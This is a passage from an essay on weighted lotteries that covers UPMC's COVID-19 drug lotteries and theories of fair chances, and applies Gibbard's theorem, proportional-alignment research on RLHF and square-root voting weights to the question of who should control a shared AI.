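Adding the adjustments together can also remove the element of chance. If the ordinary chance is above two thirds, a patient with both increases is certain to get the drug. Two reductions of 50 per cent would leave a patient with no chance, so a hospital that promises everyone a chance would have to multiply the reductions instead of adding them, or set a minimum.

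Ninety-three eligible patients at 21 hospitals entered the lottery over 24 days, and 55 got the drug. The next table compares their average chances with those in an unweighted lottery.

| Group | Unweighted chance | Weighted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Essential workers | 47% | 60% |
| Disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 48% | 57% |
| Likely to die within a year | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or similar machine | 70% | 57% |

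An unweighted lottery gives everyone who enters at the same time the same chance, so the first column differs only because supply and demand changed from week to week. The gap between 42 and 70 per cent is bigger than the effect of any of the weights. (The last row may contain an error. The table in the letter counts 16 of these patients, but its text puts them at 8 per cent of the total, or about seven.)

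The effect of the weights is harder to see in who got the drug. The estimated odds were 1.7 times as high for essential workers as for other patients, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.1. The conference release *Weighted "lottery" provides greater access to scarce COVID-19 medications* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods made up 56 per cent of the patients and got 61 per cent of the remdesivir. That is about three courses more than their proportional share of the 55.

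### An extra entry for the antibody

The second lottery was for tixagevimab with cilgavimab, an antibody combination that helped protect people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. In December 2021, UPMC learned that it would get 450 doses for more than 200,000 potentially eligible patients. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC restricted the first draw to the 10,834 patients with the most severely weakened immune systems. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries and everyone else got one.

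The 1,800 people with two entries each had about a 7 per cent chance of getting a dose, and everyone else had about 3.6 per cent. An unweighted lottery would have given everyone a 4.2 per cent chance. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 131 of the 450 doses, compared with an average of 75 in 10,000 simulations of an unweighted draw. This is much clearer evidence than the remdesivir lottery provides, because the weight was larger and far more people took part.

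Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 didn't answer repeated calls, 46 turned out to be ineligible, and 12 accepted at first but never had the injection. Winners from disadvantaged neighbourhoods took it up at the same rate as other winners, about 28 per cent, so the weighting still had its effect, and entrants from these neighbourhoods were twice as likely as others to receive the drug.

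The result for Black patients was very different. They won 41 doses, compared with about 32 in the simulations, but only three of the winners received the drug, against 118 of the 402 White winners. Staff reached fewer of them by telephone, fewer of those they reached agreed, and more were ineligible by then. Black patients were 7 per cent of the entrants, so their proportionate share of the 125 people treated would have been about nine. At three treated for every 41 winners, about 120 Black patients would have had to win to reach that share. This estimate rests on only three patients, but no plausible weight would have made up for such low uptake.

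Losing this lottery was also less serious than losing the first one. UPMC held a new draw roughly every two weeks as more doses arrived, and everyone in the priority group eventually got an offer, although some people could have caught COVID-19 while they waited.

### Why these weights?

The University of Pittsburgh policy mainly aims to protect public health and reduce the pandemic's unequal harm. It cites New York City figures showing that the death rate in very poor areas was more than twice the rate in areas with little poverty. White, in *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, argues that removing barriers to treatment only stops such inequalities from growing, and that hospitals must direct more of the drug to the groups that have suffered most in order to reduce them. He thinks this shows equal respect for everyone.

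This supports giving residents of poorer neighbourhoods a larger chance, but it doesn't show how much larger. UPMC raised their chance by a quarter in the first lottery and roughly doubled it in the second, for much the same reason. McCreary and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no consensus on such explicit criteria.

Pennsylvania's guidelines didn't allow hospitals to consider race directly, and neighbourhood is a rough substitute. Of the 1,800 people who got a second entry for the antibody, 1,421 were White and 342 were Black. The weight can still help people in poor areas, but it is limited in what it can do about racial disparities. The weights can also work against each other. In the remdesivir lottery, doctors expected 14 per cent of Black patients and 6 per cent of White patients to die within a year. That difference could be due to chance, but halving the chances of patients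 expected to die within a year cancelled nearly half of the average advantage that Black patients gained from the neighbourhood weight. The reduction for patients on ventilators, none of whom were Black, had the opposite effect. White and colleagues also worry that doctors' predictions of who will die within a year may be biased or inaccurate.

The policy gives two reasons for favouring essential workers. The first is that they can save others and keep vital services going. That is a reason to treat them, but it doesn't obviously give them a stronger claim. The same problem arises in Kamm's case of a doctor who could save another patient if he got the medicine. The second reason is that society owes something to people who take risks on its behalf. This looks like a claim, and it applies even to a bus driver who is too ill to return to work soon.

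Without a lottery, hospitals would have had to choose patients some other way. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* finds that 33 states published their methods, and that some sent remdesivir to hospitals on request or first come, first served. White and colleagues object to using first come, first served within hospitals because it favours patients who can get care quickly. *Implementation of an Approach to Equitable Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Monoclonal Antibodies* suggests narrowing the eligibility criteria until the number of patients roughly matches the supply. UPMC partly used this method too, alongside its lottery. About 95 per cent of the patients who might have benefited from the antibody were excluded from the first draw, so the exclusion affected far more people than the second entry did.

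### Impartial but unequal

Writers disagree about whether a public institution can give some patients a larger chance and still be impartial. Hugh McLachlan holds that the state should give citizens equal chances of an effective dose of a scarce vaccine, with an exception for healthcare workers. Martin Peterson would instead equalise their chances of survival. Saunders (2018), in *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines*, argues that impartiality requires neither kind of equality.

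Peterson's rule can require very unequal chances of getting the vaccine. Suppose that two people face a 40 per cent and a 20 per cent risk of death, and that one dose would fully protect either of them. Giving the first person a two-thirds chance of the dose and the second a one-third chance leaves each with a 13 per cent risk. In the antibody lottery, if the 1,800 entrants from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had faced twice the risk of the other entrants, 900 of them would have needed the drug to make the risks equal, even if it were perfectly effective. There were only 450 doses, so Peterson's rule would have given them all to entrants from disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

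One of Saunders's cases has the structure of Taurek's. Alpha needs 100 ml of vaccine, Beta and Gamma need 50 ml each, and only 100 ml is available. Timmermann's lottery would give Beta and Gamma twice Alpha's chance. You could also split the vaccine into two 50 ml doses and hold a separate draw for each among the people who still need vaccine. Alpha must then win both draws, which has a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, while Beta and Gamma each have a chance of 11/18. Treating people alike at every stage can therefore still give them very unequal chances. This method can also waste a dose on Alpha. Saunders doesn't try to settle which method is best.

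In Saunders's other case, giving priority to someone who works in vaccine production improves everyone's chance of getting a dose. Suppose there are 50 doses for 100 people, and the worker can make ten more once she is vaccinated. If she gets the first dose, the other 99 people share 59 doses, and their chances rise from 50 to about 60 per cent. Saunders concedes that this is unfair, since she has no special claim to a better chance, but he thinks it is good policy because nobody is worse off.

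This argument can't justify the Pittsburgh weights. Treating a grocery clerk doesn't produce more remdesivir, so a larger chance for her means a smaller one for someone else. Saunders shows that unequal chances can be impartial, but UPMC still has to persuade the patients whose chances its weights reduce that the reasons for the weights are good.

### Do people want a lottery?

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 both need the only place in intensive care. The man caused the accident that injured them, but he has longer to live. Of 61 students who judged the arguments for each patient, 59 per cent found them equally strong. Of another 58 students who were asked what to do, only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin.

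The gap was about as large when students considered fairness. Of 45 students, 76 per cent judged the arguments equally fair, while 36 per cent of another 45 thought the coin toss was fairest. With a kidney and two male patients, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. When the choice was only between a play and a concert, 52 per cent were willing to toss a coin, so people don't seem to object to coin tosses in general.

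Keren and Teigen treat the gap as an inconsistency between judgement and choice. That may be too strong, because someone can find the arguments equally good and still think it permissible to pick a patient, as Henning does. The two patients also may not have equal claims, since one is younger and the other is innocent. But removing these differences didn't make a coin toss much more acceptable. Students who read only about two middle-aged women, with no reason to prefer either, rated its acceptability at 3.0 out of 10.

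The wording of the option strongly affected how many people chose it. In an experiment with 152 students, 30 per cent of those who could choose to "toss a coin" did so. The figure rose to 67 per cent when the option was to use "a random device", and to 78 per cent when it was to give both patients an equal chance. People also rated the coin higher when the doctor might be biased. Its average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 when the doctor in the kidney case was distantly related to one of the patients.

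These results are only partly encouraging for weighted lotteries, because an organiser can't use the most popular description when the chances aren't equal. VitalTalk's *Remdesivir scarce resource FAQ and Delivering Serious News* (2020), a guide for clinicians, calls a lottery the fairest way to decide who gets the drug, then explains who has a larger or smaller chance and why. Giving reasons might help. Keren and Teigen mention a New York judge who tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail, and his critics complained about the lack of reasoning rather than the sentence. Weights reflect reasons, but people can also disagree about the weights.

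Neither these experiments nor the Pittsburgh reports test proportional chances directly. Keren and Teigen's cases always involve two people and offer only equal chances, so they don't show whether people would accept a lottery that gave the five a five-sixths chance and David one sixth. UPMC's patient and family advisory committee endorsed the remdesivir lottery, which is some evidence that a weighted draw can be acceptable, but the published reports don't record what the losing patients thought of it. A useful experiment would describe the drug case to several groups of people, vary the numbers, and let them choose between saving the five, a coin toss and a proportional lottery.

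### Checking the draw

Under the University of Pittsburgh policy, the lottery is run by a team separate from the doctors who treat the patients. Its members don't see patients' names, ages, race or disabilities. Two of them witness each draw and record the patient's number and the highest number that would have won. Anyone who sees this record can check that the right patients got the drug. The record can't show whether someone disliked the first number and drew again, so the check still depends on honest witnesses.

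Patients can appeal if the team gets a fact wrong, such as whether they live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, but they can't appeal against the weights themselves. This prevents people from reopening the whole policy whenever they lose, but it is reasonable only if the public could challenge the weights beforehand. UPMC consulted its advisory committee of patients and relatives and put the policy online, though such a committee can't represent everyone who might need the drug.

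Weights set in advance should still be revised in light of evidence like the new findings about patients on ventilators. But it is safer to make such changes between draws, for stated reasons, and without knowing which patients will gain. The same applies to the baseline, which is easier to overlook. UPMC reassessed it every week, and the week in which patients fell ill sometimes affected their chances more than their weights did. An organiser who publishes the weights but can freely change the baseline still has a lot of control over who wins.

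## What happens when a draw decides whose wishes an AI follows?

The Pittsburgh lotteries offered each winner a course of a drug for themselves, but the winner of a draw for control of a shared AI decides how it treats everyone, including the losers. The organiser of such a draw also has to ask people what they want, and those people may have reasons to lie.

### Drawing a person

Suppose that *n* people share an AI that can follow only one of several policies, and that each person ranks the policies without ties. In a random dictatorship, the organiser gives each person a weight before anyone votes, and the weights add up to one. The organiser then draws one person, using the weights as chances, and the AI follows that person's favourite policy. So

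a policy's chance = the sum of the weights of everyone who ranks it first.

If everyone has a weight of 1/*n*, this is Timmermann's individualist lottery, with a policy's supporters in place of the people on a rock. If 60 out of 100 people rank X first and 40 rank Y first, X has a 60 per cent chance.

Unlike people waiting for rescue on a rock, voters can choose which group they are counted in, so under some other ways of weighting groups they can gain by misreporting their first choice. Suppose that 50 people support policy P, 30 support Q and 20 support R, and that the organiser weights each group by the square of its size. P then has a chance of 2,500/3,800, or 65.8 per cent, which leaves 34.2 per cent for Q and R together. If one of R's supporters votes for Q instead, the combined chance of Q and R rises to 1,322/3,822, or 34.6 per cent. An R supporter who likes Q nearly as much as R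 and can't stand P would therefore do better to vote for Q. Under a random dictatorship with equal weights, switching doesn't reduce P's chance, which stays at 50 per cent however the other 50 people divide their votes between Q and R.

### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed how few rules avoid this kind of trick. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a chance for each policy, and two requirements on them:

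- *Strategy-proofness*: nobody can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit and however strongly the person prefers one policy to another.
- *Efficiency*: if everyone ranks one policy above another, the lower one has no chance.

If there are at least three policies, only random dictatorships meet both requirements. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein and derives it from a broader theorem. He proves that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules that depend on only one person's ballot and rules that can choose only between two fixed policies. One such mixture is to draw two policies at random and hold a majority vote between them.

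Efficiency excludes the two-policy rules, because everyone might prefer a third policy to both. It also requires a one-ballot rule to choose the favourite of the person whose ballot it uses. If the rule ever chose another policy, it would make the same choice when everyone else had the same ranking, and then everyone would prefer their shared favourite. That leaves only rules that draw a person and give them their favourite. These are strategy-proof because your ballot matters only if the organiser draws it, and then you get whatever you put first.

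The theorem allows any weights, including a weight of one for a single permanent dictator. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt 2017) explains that only equal weights remain if we add *anonymity*, which requires that the chances don't depend on who submitted which ballot. Suppose Ann ranks P first, Bill ranks Q first and everyone else ranks R first. P's chance then equals Ann's weight. If Ann and Bill swap ballots, P's chance becomes Bill's weight. Anonymity requires P's chance to stay the same, so the two weights must be equal. The same argument applies to any other pair of people.

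Strategy-proofness gives a stronger argument for exactly proportional chances than any that applies in the drug case, because it rules out squared weights, which Kamm's complaint about making a difference couldn't do. The argument doesn't help show that David should get one chance in six, because he and the five have no ballots to falsify. It also doesn't apply when there are only two policies, since majority rule is then strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous too. In Brandt's example, two people want one policy and a third wants another. The average chance of getting one's way is 2/3 under majority rule and 5/9 under the proportional draw, but majority rule gives the third person no chance.

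Gibbard proved the theorem but called random dictatorship, where one ballot is drawn from a hat, unattractive. He thought that any mixture of one-ballot and two-policy rules was "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Brandt, by contrast, thinks the version with equal weights is highly fair. Both views are reasonable. Everyone has the same chance of deciding, but the organiser ignores every ballot except the one drawn, even if the others would reveal a policy that everyone could live with.

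### A compromise that nobody ranks first

Suppose 60 people want X and 40 want Y. Each values their favourite at 1 and the other group's favourite at 0, and everyone values a third policy, Z, at 0.9. Nobody ranks Z first, so it cannot be chosen by a random dictatorship.

| Procedure | Value to each supporter of X | Value to each supporter of Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
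| Adopt X | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Adopt Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Everyone would rather have Z than the draw. The draw is still efficient in the sense of Gibbard's theorem, because whichever of X and Y wins, its supporters prefer it to Z. The draw is wasteful only if we compare people's prospects *before* it takes place. Z doesn't have to be worth nearly as much as 0.9 for this to be true, since any policy worth more than 0.6 to the first group and more than 0.4 to the second would be better than the draw for all 100 people.

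Gibbard uses a compromise of this kind to prove a further result. Suppose a rule must never give people one lottery when they would all prefer another. With three or more policies, the only strategy-proof rules that meet this stronger requirement give all the power to one fixed person. So an organiser who wants honest ballots must either accept a permanent dictator or sometimes miss a compromise that everyone prefers.

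The obvious remedy is to adopt Z whenever everyone says they prefer it to the draw. This works in the example, but it gives people a new reason to lie. Suppose 59 of X's 60 supporters value Z at only 0.595, and the last one values it at 0.95. The 59 will refuse Z, since the draw is worth 0.6 to them. If the last supporter pretends to want Y, X's chance falls to 59 per cent, and the 59 now prefer Z. The liar gets 0.95 instead of 0.6. The case is contrived, and an organiser might well tolerate some such lying to reach Z. The drug case has no option like Z, since no choice there gives all six people a better prospect than the lottery does.

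### Approving of several policies

A random dictatorship needs each person to have a single favourite, but people often find it easier to say which policies are acceptable. Brandt describes an extension that allows ties in people's rankings, in which the organiser puts everyone in a random order and each person in turn narrows the list to the policies they like best among those that remain.

If people only approve or disapprove of each policy, this is the repeated individualist lottery from the overlap cases. The people who approve of a policy form its outcome group. Anyone who approves of none of the remaining policies has no effect on the list, so the next person to affect it is equally likely to be any of those the AI can still satisfy along with the first. Economists also call the rule random priority. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong studied approve-or-disapprove choices in 2005, and Brandt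 credits them, among others, with the condition that everyone should have some chance of a policy they don't rank last. Random priority meets this condition because each person has at least a 1/*n* chance of going first.

Random priority encourages honesty only if people regard the policies they approve of as equally good, and X's supporters like X slightly more than Z. If they approve of both, and Y's supporters approve of Y and Z, the AI follows Z whatever the order. But if one of X's supporters approves only of X, the AI follows X whenever that person comes before all 40 supporters of Y, which has a chance of 1/41. That person's expected value rises from 0.9 to about 0.902. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would approve of Z, and the groups would be back to 0.6 and 0.4.

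Even then, random priority can be wasteful. In the earlier case of 1,000 people, where a choice can satisfy either half of them or any two, it gives each person about a 25 per cent chance, while a coin toss between the halves would give everyone 50 per cent. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that once rankings can contain ties, every extension of random dictatorship violates either efficiency, now applied to lotteries, or even a much weaker form of strategy-proofness. Random priority is easy to run, but Brandt reports that calculating the exact chances is computationally intractable, so an organiser with many voters could publish only estimates.

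### What comparisons can't reveal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses rather than rank policies for an AI. Developers fit a score to these comparisons and train the model to give high-scoring responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, an idealised version of this training produces a model that always gives that response. So does an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix can beat. Both methods thus always follow a bare majority, much as some rescuers would always save the greater number.

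Kim and colleagues want the model to give each response about as often as people rank it first. Let *w* be the share of people who rank a response first and *π* the chance that the model gives it. A method has *population-proportional alignment* of strength *α* if

*π*/*w* ≥ *α*

for every response that somebody ranks first. A random dictatorship with equal weights has *α* = 1. A value of 0.5 means that every group gets at least half its proportional share. The definition looks only at first choices, so a method can score perfectly and still never produce Z.

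No method based only on how many people prefer each response in each pair can reach *α* = 1 in every case. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations.

| Population | Rankings | Share ranking A, B, C first |
|---|---|---|
| One | A third each: A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two | Two thirds: A, B, C; one third: C, B, A | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. But a random dictatorship would give B a one-third chance in the first population and none in the second.

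With many responses, the guarantee can be very weak. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair among 20 responses. The data give no reason to prefer any response, so the safest course is to give each a 5 per cent chance. But half the people might rank the same response first while the other half rank it last. Those who rank it first would then get only a tenth of their proportional share of 50 per cent. In general, no method can guarantee more than *α* = 2/*M* with *M* responses.

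The comparisons do set an upper limit on each response's share of first choices. Anyone who ranks A first will choose A in every comparison, so A's share can't exceed its *worst* result against any other response. Kim and colleagues set the chances in proportion to these limits. In the example, limits of 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C give chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Every group then gets at least three quarters of its proportional share, whichever population is the real one. A parameter, *β*, shifts the chances towards responses with higher limits. At *β* = 0 the method aims for proportionality, and at high values it favours a response that beats every other by a majority.

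They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and then on a small language model. The table compares *β* = 0 with standard methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant of RLHF. The win rate is how often people would prefer the result to a randomly chosen film or, in the language model test, to the original model's response.

| Test | Method | Win rate | *α* |
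|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 0.77 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional method | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional method | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional method | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Style | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Style | Proportional method | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The film results are fairly good, since no group gets less than about half its share. The language-model results are much weaker. In the colour test, simulated people chose among ten colours. The trained model scored 0.09, while a model that named a colour at random would score at least 0.1, because each colour would have a 10 per cent chance and no group can be larger than the whole population. In the tests of expertise and style, another language model, GPT-4.1, made the comparisons and classified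 the responses, which adds noise.

The method also limits how much a group can gain by lying, but the guarantee is fairly weak. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share *w* of the population can never raise its favourite's chance above (1 + *w*)/2. They also prove a sharper limit, which is at most about 56 per cent for a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Under a random dictatorship, a group of that size could never get more than 20 per cent. With only a few policies, it would be much simpler to ask people for their favourite, but a language model has too many possible responses for anyone to rank.

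### One draw or many

Kim and colleagues' chances apply to each response separately, so different people may get their way on different occasions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how a draw for each decision relates to a single draw for control.

In their model, an AI makes many choices between two options, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Each option has measurable features, such as the patient's years of waiting, and people value these features differently. The AI's *impact* is its average effect on each feature, compared with choosing at random. To find a person's welfare, you multiply the impact on each feature by the value they place on it, then add up the results.

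A random dictatorship is strategy-proof in this model, but so is a separate vote on each choice, as long as extra support never lowers an option's chance. Nobody gains by lying in these votes, because a person's welfare is a sum over all the choices and a vote on one doesn't affect the others. Gibbard's theorem assumes that people might have any ranking of the AI's possible policies. Here their preferences have to follow from the values they place on the features, so there are fewer possible lies. This weakens the case for proportional chances, because majority voting on each choice also gives people no reason to lie, and a group of 60 could then outvote the other 40 every time.

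Wojtowicz and colleagues show that drawing one person to control every choice gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing a new person for each choice. Developers can also build the draw into a single model whose random answers match the lottery's average impact, either exactly or as closely as the developers like, so they wouldn't need to hold a visible lottery.

Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is already close to a draw of this kind. If the people who compare responses always choose consistently, and each person's share of the comparisons is the same for every question, the trained model is equivalent to a random dictatorship weighted by those shares, so someone who does twice as many comparisons has twice the weight. Kim and colleagues find instead that RLHF ignores a minority of 49 per cent, because they assume the model always gives the response with the highest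 score, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues assume it varies its answers according to the preferences it has learned. Which account is closer to a real system depends on how strongly the developers push the model towards high scores.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also use people's choices from four datasets to calculate how much welfare an equal-weight random dictatorship loses compared with an AI that maximises total welfare.

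| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which language-model response is better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom to spare in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the gap between the majority's share and the minority's, so 0.66 means an average split of 83 to 17. The draw loses more when people disagree more, because it follows the minority more often. These percentages are shares of the gain over choosing at random, so the losses look larger than they would as shares of total welfare. If only X and Y were available, a coin toss would have an average value of 0.5, the proportional draw 0.52 and adopting X 0.6, so the draw would lose 80 per cent of the possible gain. By the same measure, a proportional lottery between David and the five loses a third.

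"Welfare" also has an unusual meaning in most of these datasets. The people who chose between kidney patients were not patients themselves, so the welfare loss measures how far an AI departs from the respondents' judgements, not how many patients it harms. The model also infers the strength of people's preferences partly from how predictably they choose, so it can mistake careful answers for strong preferences. The pattern across the four datasets is probably more reliable than the individual figures.

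In theory, the loss can approach the whole gain. It is greatest when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, since the draw will usually follow the mild preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in their data. They found that some people were worse off under both the random dictatorship and the rule that maximises total welfare than if the AI had chosen at random. They also found that welfare varied less between people under the random dictatorship than under the other rule when choices were nearly deterministic.

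Their remedy is to maximise the total subject to a floor for each person, such as what that person would expect from the draw. With floors of 0.6 for X's supporters and 0.4 for Y's, this rule would select Z. The floors have the same effect as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below them. But applying the rule requires knowing how much each person stands to lose, so people have a reason to exaggerate.

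### How control differs from rescue

People can share control of an AI, whereas a rescuer can't give David five sixths of a rescue. Brandt notes that we can read the chances in a lottery as shares of time or money. X's supporters could direct the AI for 60 days out of every 100 and Y's supporters for the other 40. Drawing a new person for each decision has a similar effect. Over 1,000 independent decisions, X's supporters would usually get their way between 57 and 63 per cent of the time, whereas a single draw would give them either every decision or none. Brandt warns that a draw can impose a policy that most people oppose and may resist. A single draw between X and Y has a 40 per cent chance of selecting Y, the minority's choice.

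Sharing doesn't always help, because some decisions are irreversible, and an AI that changes its policy every week might be worse for everyone than one that follows either policy consistently. Taking turns also doesn't solve the problem of Z, since 60 days of X and 40 of Y are still worth only 0.6 and 0.4 on average. But where people can take turns, an organiser needs a reason to prefer a single draw, unlike a rescuer with one indivisible drug.

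It is also less clear what people have a claim to. David has a claim to a good for himself, and if he wins, his treatment does nothing further to the five. But someone who wins control of a shared AI decides what it does to other people. Everyone plausibly has a claim to be treated decently by the AI, and perhaps to have some say in what it does, but it is doubtful that anyone has a claim to decide how it treats everyone else.

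This difference removes a limit on the expected loss from a draw. In a rescue, a proportional draw between one person and any number of others loses less than one life on average, compared with saving the larger group. Suppose instead that 99 people want X, which is worth 1 to each of them and 0 to the last person. She wants W, which is worth 1 to her and −10 to each of the others. A random dictatorship gives W a 1 per cent chance. Compared with adopting X, this lowers the expected total by 99 × 0.11 − 0.01, or about 10.9. If W were worth nothing to the others, the loss would be 0.98, the same as in a draw between saving 99 people and saving one. The loss grows without limit as W gets worse for the others, and Gibbard's efficiency requirement doesn't exclude W, because one person ranks it first. An organiser could remove W from the ballot before the draw, but deciding which policies to remove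 would itself give the organiser some control over the AI.

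## Should chances to control a shared AI be equal for persons or for groups?

A random dictatorship with equal weights gives every person the same chance of deciding what a shared AI does. But states, cultures or firms might insist that the chances go to them instead, since they already bargain on people's behalf. Even if everyone has agreed to hold a draw, equal treatment could mean equal chances for persons or for groups, and the two can be very different.

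### Three countries

Suppose 1,000 people share an AI and live in three countries of 600, 300 and 100 people. Assume for now that people in the same country agree on what the AI should do. The table shows each country's chance of control under three rules. Under the square-root rule, a country's weight is the square root of its population, so the weights are about 24.5, 17.3 and 10.

| Rule | Large country (600) | Middle country (300) | Small country (100) |
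|---|---|---|---|
| Equal persons | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Square roots | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Equal countries | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If each person holds one ticket, a country's chance is the sum of its citizens' tickets, so treating persons equally is the same as weighting countries by population. The two can differ if groups hold the tickets. Suppose the people of the large country disagree, and 350 of them always outvote the other 250. If the country holds 600 of the 1,000 tickets, the 350 have a 60 per cent chance of getting their way, and the other 250 people's tickets add to the chance of a policy they oppose. If each person holds a ticket instead, the 350 have a 35 per cent chance of getting their way and the 250 have a 25 per cent chance.

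Groups can also overlap. Suppose a firm with 200 employees, all from the large country, gets 200 tickets of its own. Each employee then counts twice, and the small country's chance falls from 10 to 8.3 per cent because there are now 1,200 tickets, although nobody has moved or changed their mind. The organiser could make each employee divide one ticket between country and firm, much as claimants divide their baseline chances in Vong's lotteries. This is harder with cultures, because people may disagree about who belongs to which.

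### Splitting and merging

Now suppose the large country splits into two countries of 300 people, and both still want the same policy.

| Rule | Chance of the large country | Combined chance of its two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal persons | 60% | 60% |
| Square roots | 47% | 56% |
| Equal countries | 33% | 50% |

If countries get equal chances, or chances proportional to the square roots of their populations, the split raises the combined chance of the large country's people and lowers everyone else's. The small country's chance falls from 33 to 25 per cent under the equal rule, and from 19 to 16 per cent under the square-root rule. Each half has a lower chance than the undivided country had, so splitting benefits them only if they trust each other. But people who agree can split formally and still act together.

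The large country could go further and declare itself 600 countries of one person each, which would give it a 99.7 per cent chance under equal countries and about 96 per cent under square roots. No organiser would accept that, but rejecting it would mean deciding which countries are genuine, and a region that wants independence may not agree with the decision. If every country split as far as it could, both rules would give the same chances as equal persons.

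Merging has the opposite effect. If the middle and small countries united, their combined chance under square roots would fall from 53 to 45 per cent. If populations were squared instead, merging would raise their combined chance from 22 to 31 per cent.

Only proportional weights avoid both problems. Let *f*(*n*) be the weight of a country with *n* people. If splitting never changes a country's total weight, then splitting it into single persons doesn't either, so

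*f*(*n*) = *n* × *f*(1).

This practical argument for giving persons equal chances doesn't depend on any view about what groups deserve. It is weaker if the list of groups is old and hard to change, as with existing states.

### One vote from the hat

Saunders (2010) offers a more direct argument for giving persons equal chances in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. He calls a random dictatorship with equal weights *lottery voting*. He thinks it is democratic because a decision depends on what people vote for and everyone has an equal chance of influencing it. Majority rule is a separate idea that needs its own defence.

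Saunders's main example is a society in which three quarters of the people are "economizers", who care only about material possessions, and one quarter are "aesthetes", who will pay more for beauty and a clean environment. If the two groups disagree on four decisions, majority rule gives all four to the economizers, which seems unfair. Tossing a coin each time would give the aesthetes two on average, but he thinks this is also unfair, because they are only a quarter of the population. Proportional chances would give them one on average.

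The objection to tossing a coin applies equally to giving each of the three countries a one-third chance. Saunders holds that people in a democracy are owed equal respect as agents rather than equal satisfaction, so their votes should have equal influence even if some people are more likely to get their way. He finds proportional chances easier to defend in voting than in a rescue, because it is more plausible that neither outcome is worse overall and that people want to count in the decision, not just to win.

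Saunders thinks lottery voting makes sense only when a lasting minority would otherwise always lose, and that it suits cases where no option is terrible and the stakes are fairly small. When the decision is who controls a powerful AI, some options might be terrible and the stakes might be large. That is a reason to doubt whether to hold a lottery at all, but it isn't a reason to give equal chances to groups rather than persons once people have decided to hold one.

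He also suggests that an organiser could ignore options with less than 10 per cent support, to keep out the wishes of "a few crackpots". Under this threshold, the small country, with 100 of the 1,000 people in the three countries, would have a 10 per cent chance, but it would have none if one of its people emigrated to the middle country. A threshold also brings back the reward for merging, because two groups with 6 per cent support each would have no chance separately but a 12 per cent chance if they merged.

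### When equal influence means square roots

If the aim is equal influence, proportional weights may not achieve it when countries hold the lottery tickets. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose noticed a similar difficulty in 1946. According to *Penrose’s Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he proposed square-root weights for the UN General Assembly when many people hoped that the UN would become a kind of federal world government.

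Penrose considered voting at two levels. Each country holds a majority vote, and its delegate then casts one block vote in a council. You change the outcome only if your vote decides your country's position and your country's vote decides the council's. Your vote is less likely to decide your country's position if the country is large. *Voting in the European Union* gives the example of an average German, who has less influence on his government's vote than a citizen of Luxembourg has on hers.

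To see how much harder it is, suppose that a country has *n* = 2*j* + 1 voters and that the other 2*j* each vote yes or no as if by tossing a coin. Your vote decides the matter if they are evenly split, and the chance of this is

C(2*j*, *j*)/2²ʲ ≈ √(2/(π*n*)),

where C(2*j*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* people vote yes. This is about 3.3 per cent in the large country, 4.6 per cent in the middle one and 8.0 per cent in the small one. If one country has four times as many people as another, each of its citizens has half the chance. As *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) explains, the larger country should then be twice as likely to decide the council's vote, not four times as likely.

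A council can't easily put this into practice, because a country's power may not match its share of the votes. If our three countries had 47, 33 and 19 votes and needed a majority, any two could outvote the third, so all three would have the same power. Saunders mentions that the weighted votes of the European Economic Community in 1958 gave Luxembourg no power. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) adjusts the share of votes needed to win to deal with this problem. A lottery needs no such adjustment, since a country with 19 per cent of the tickets wins 19 per cent of the time.

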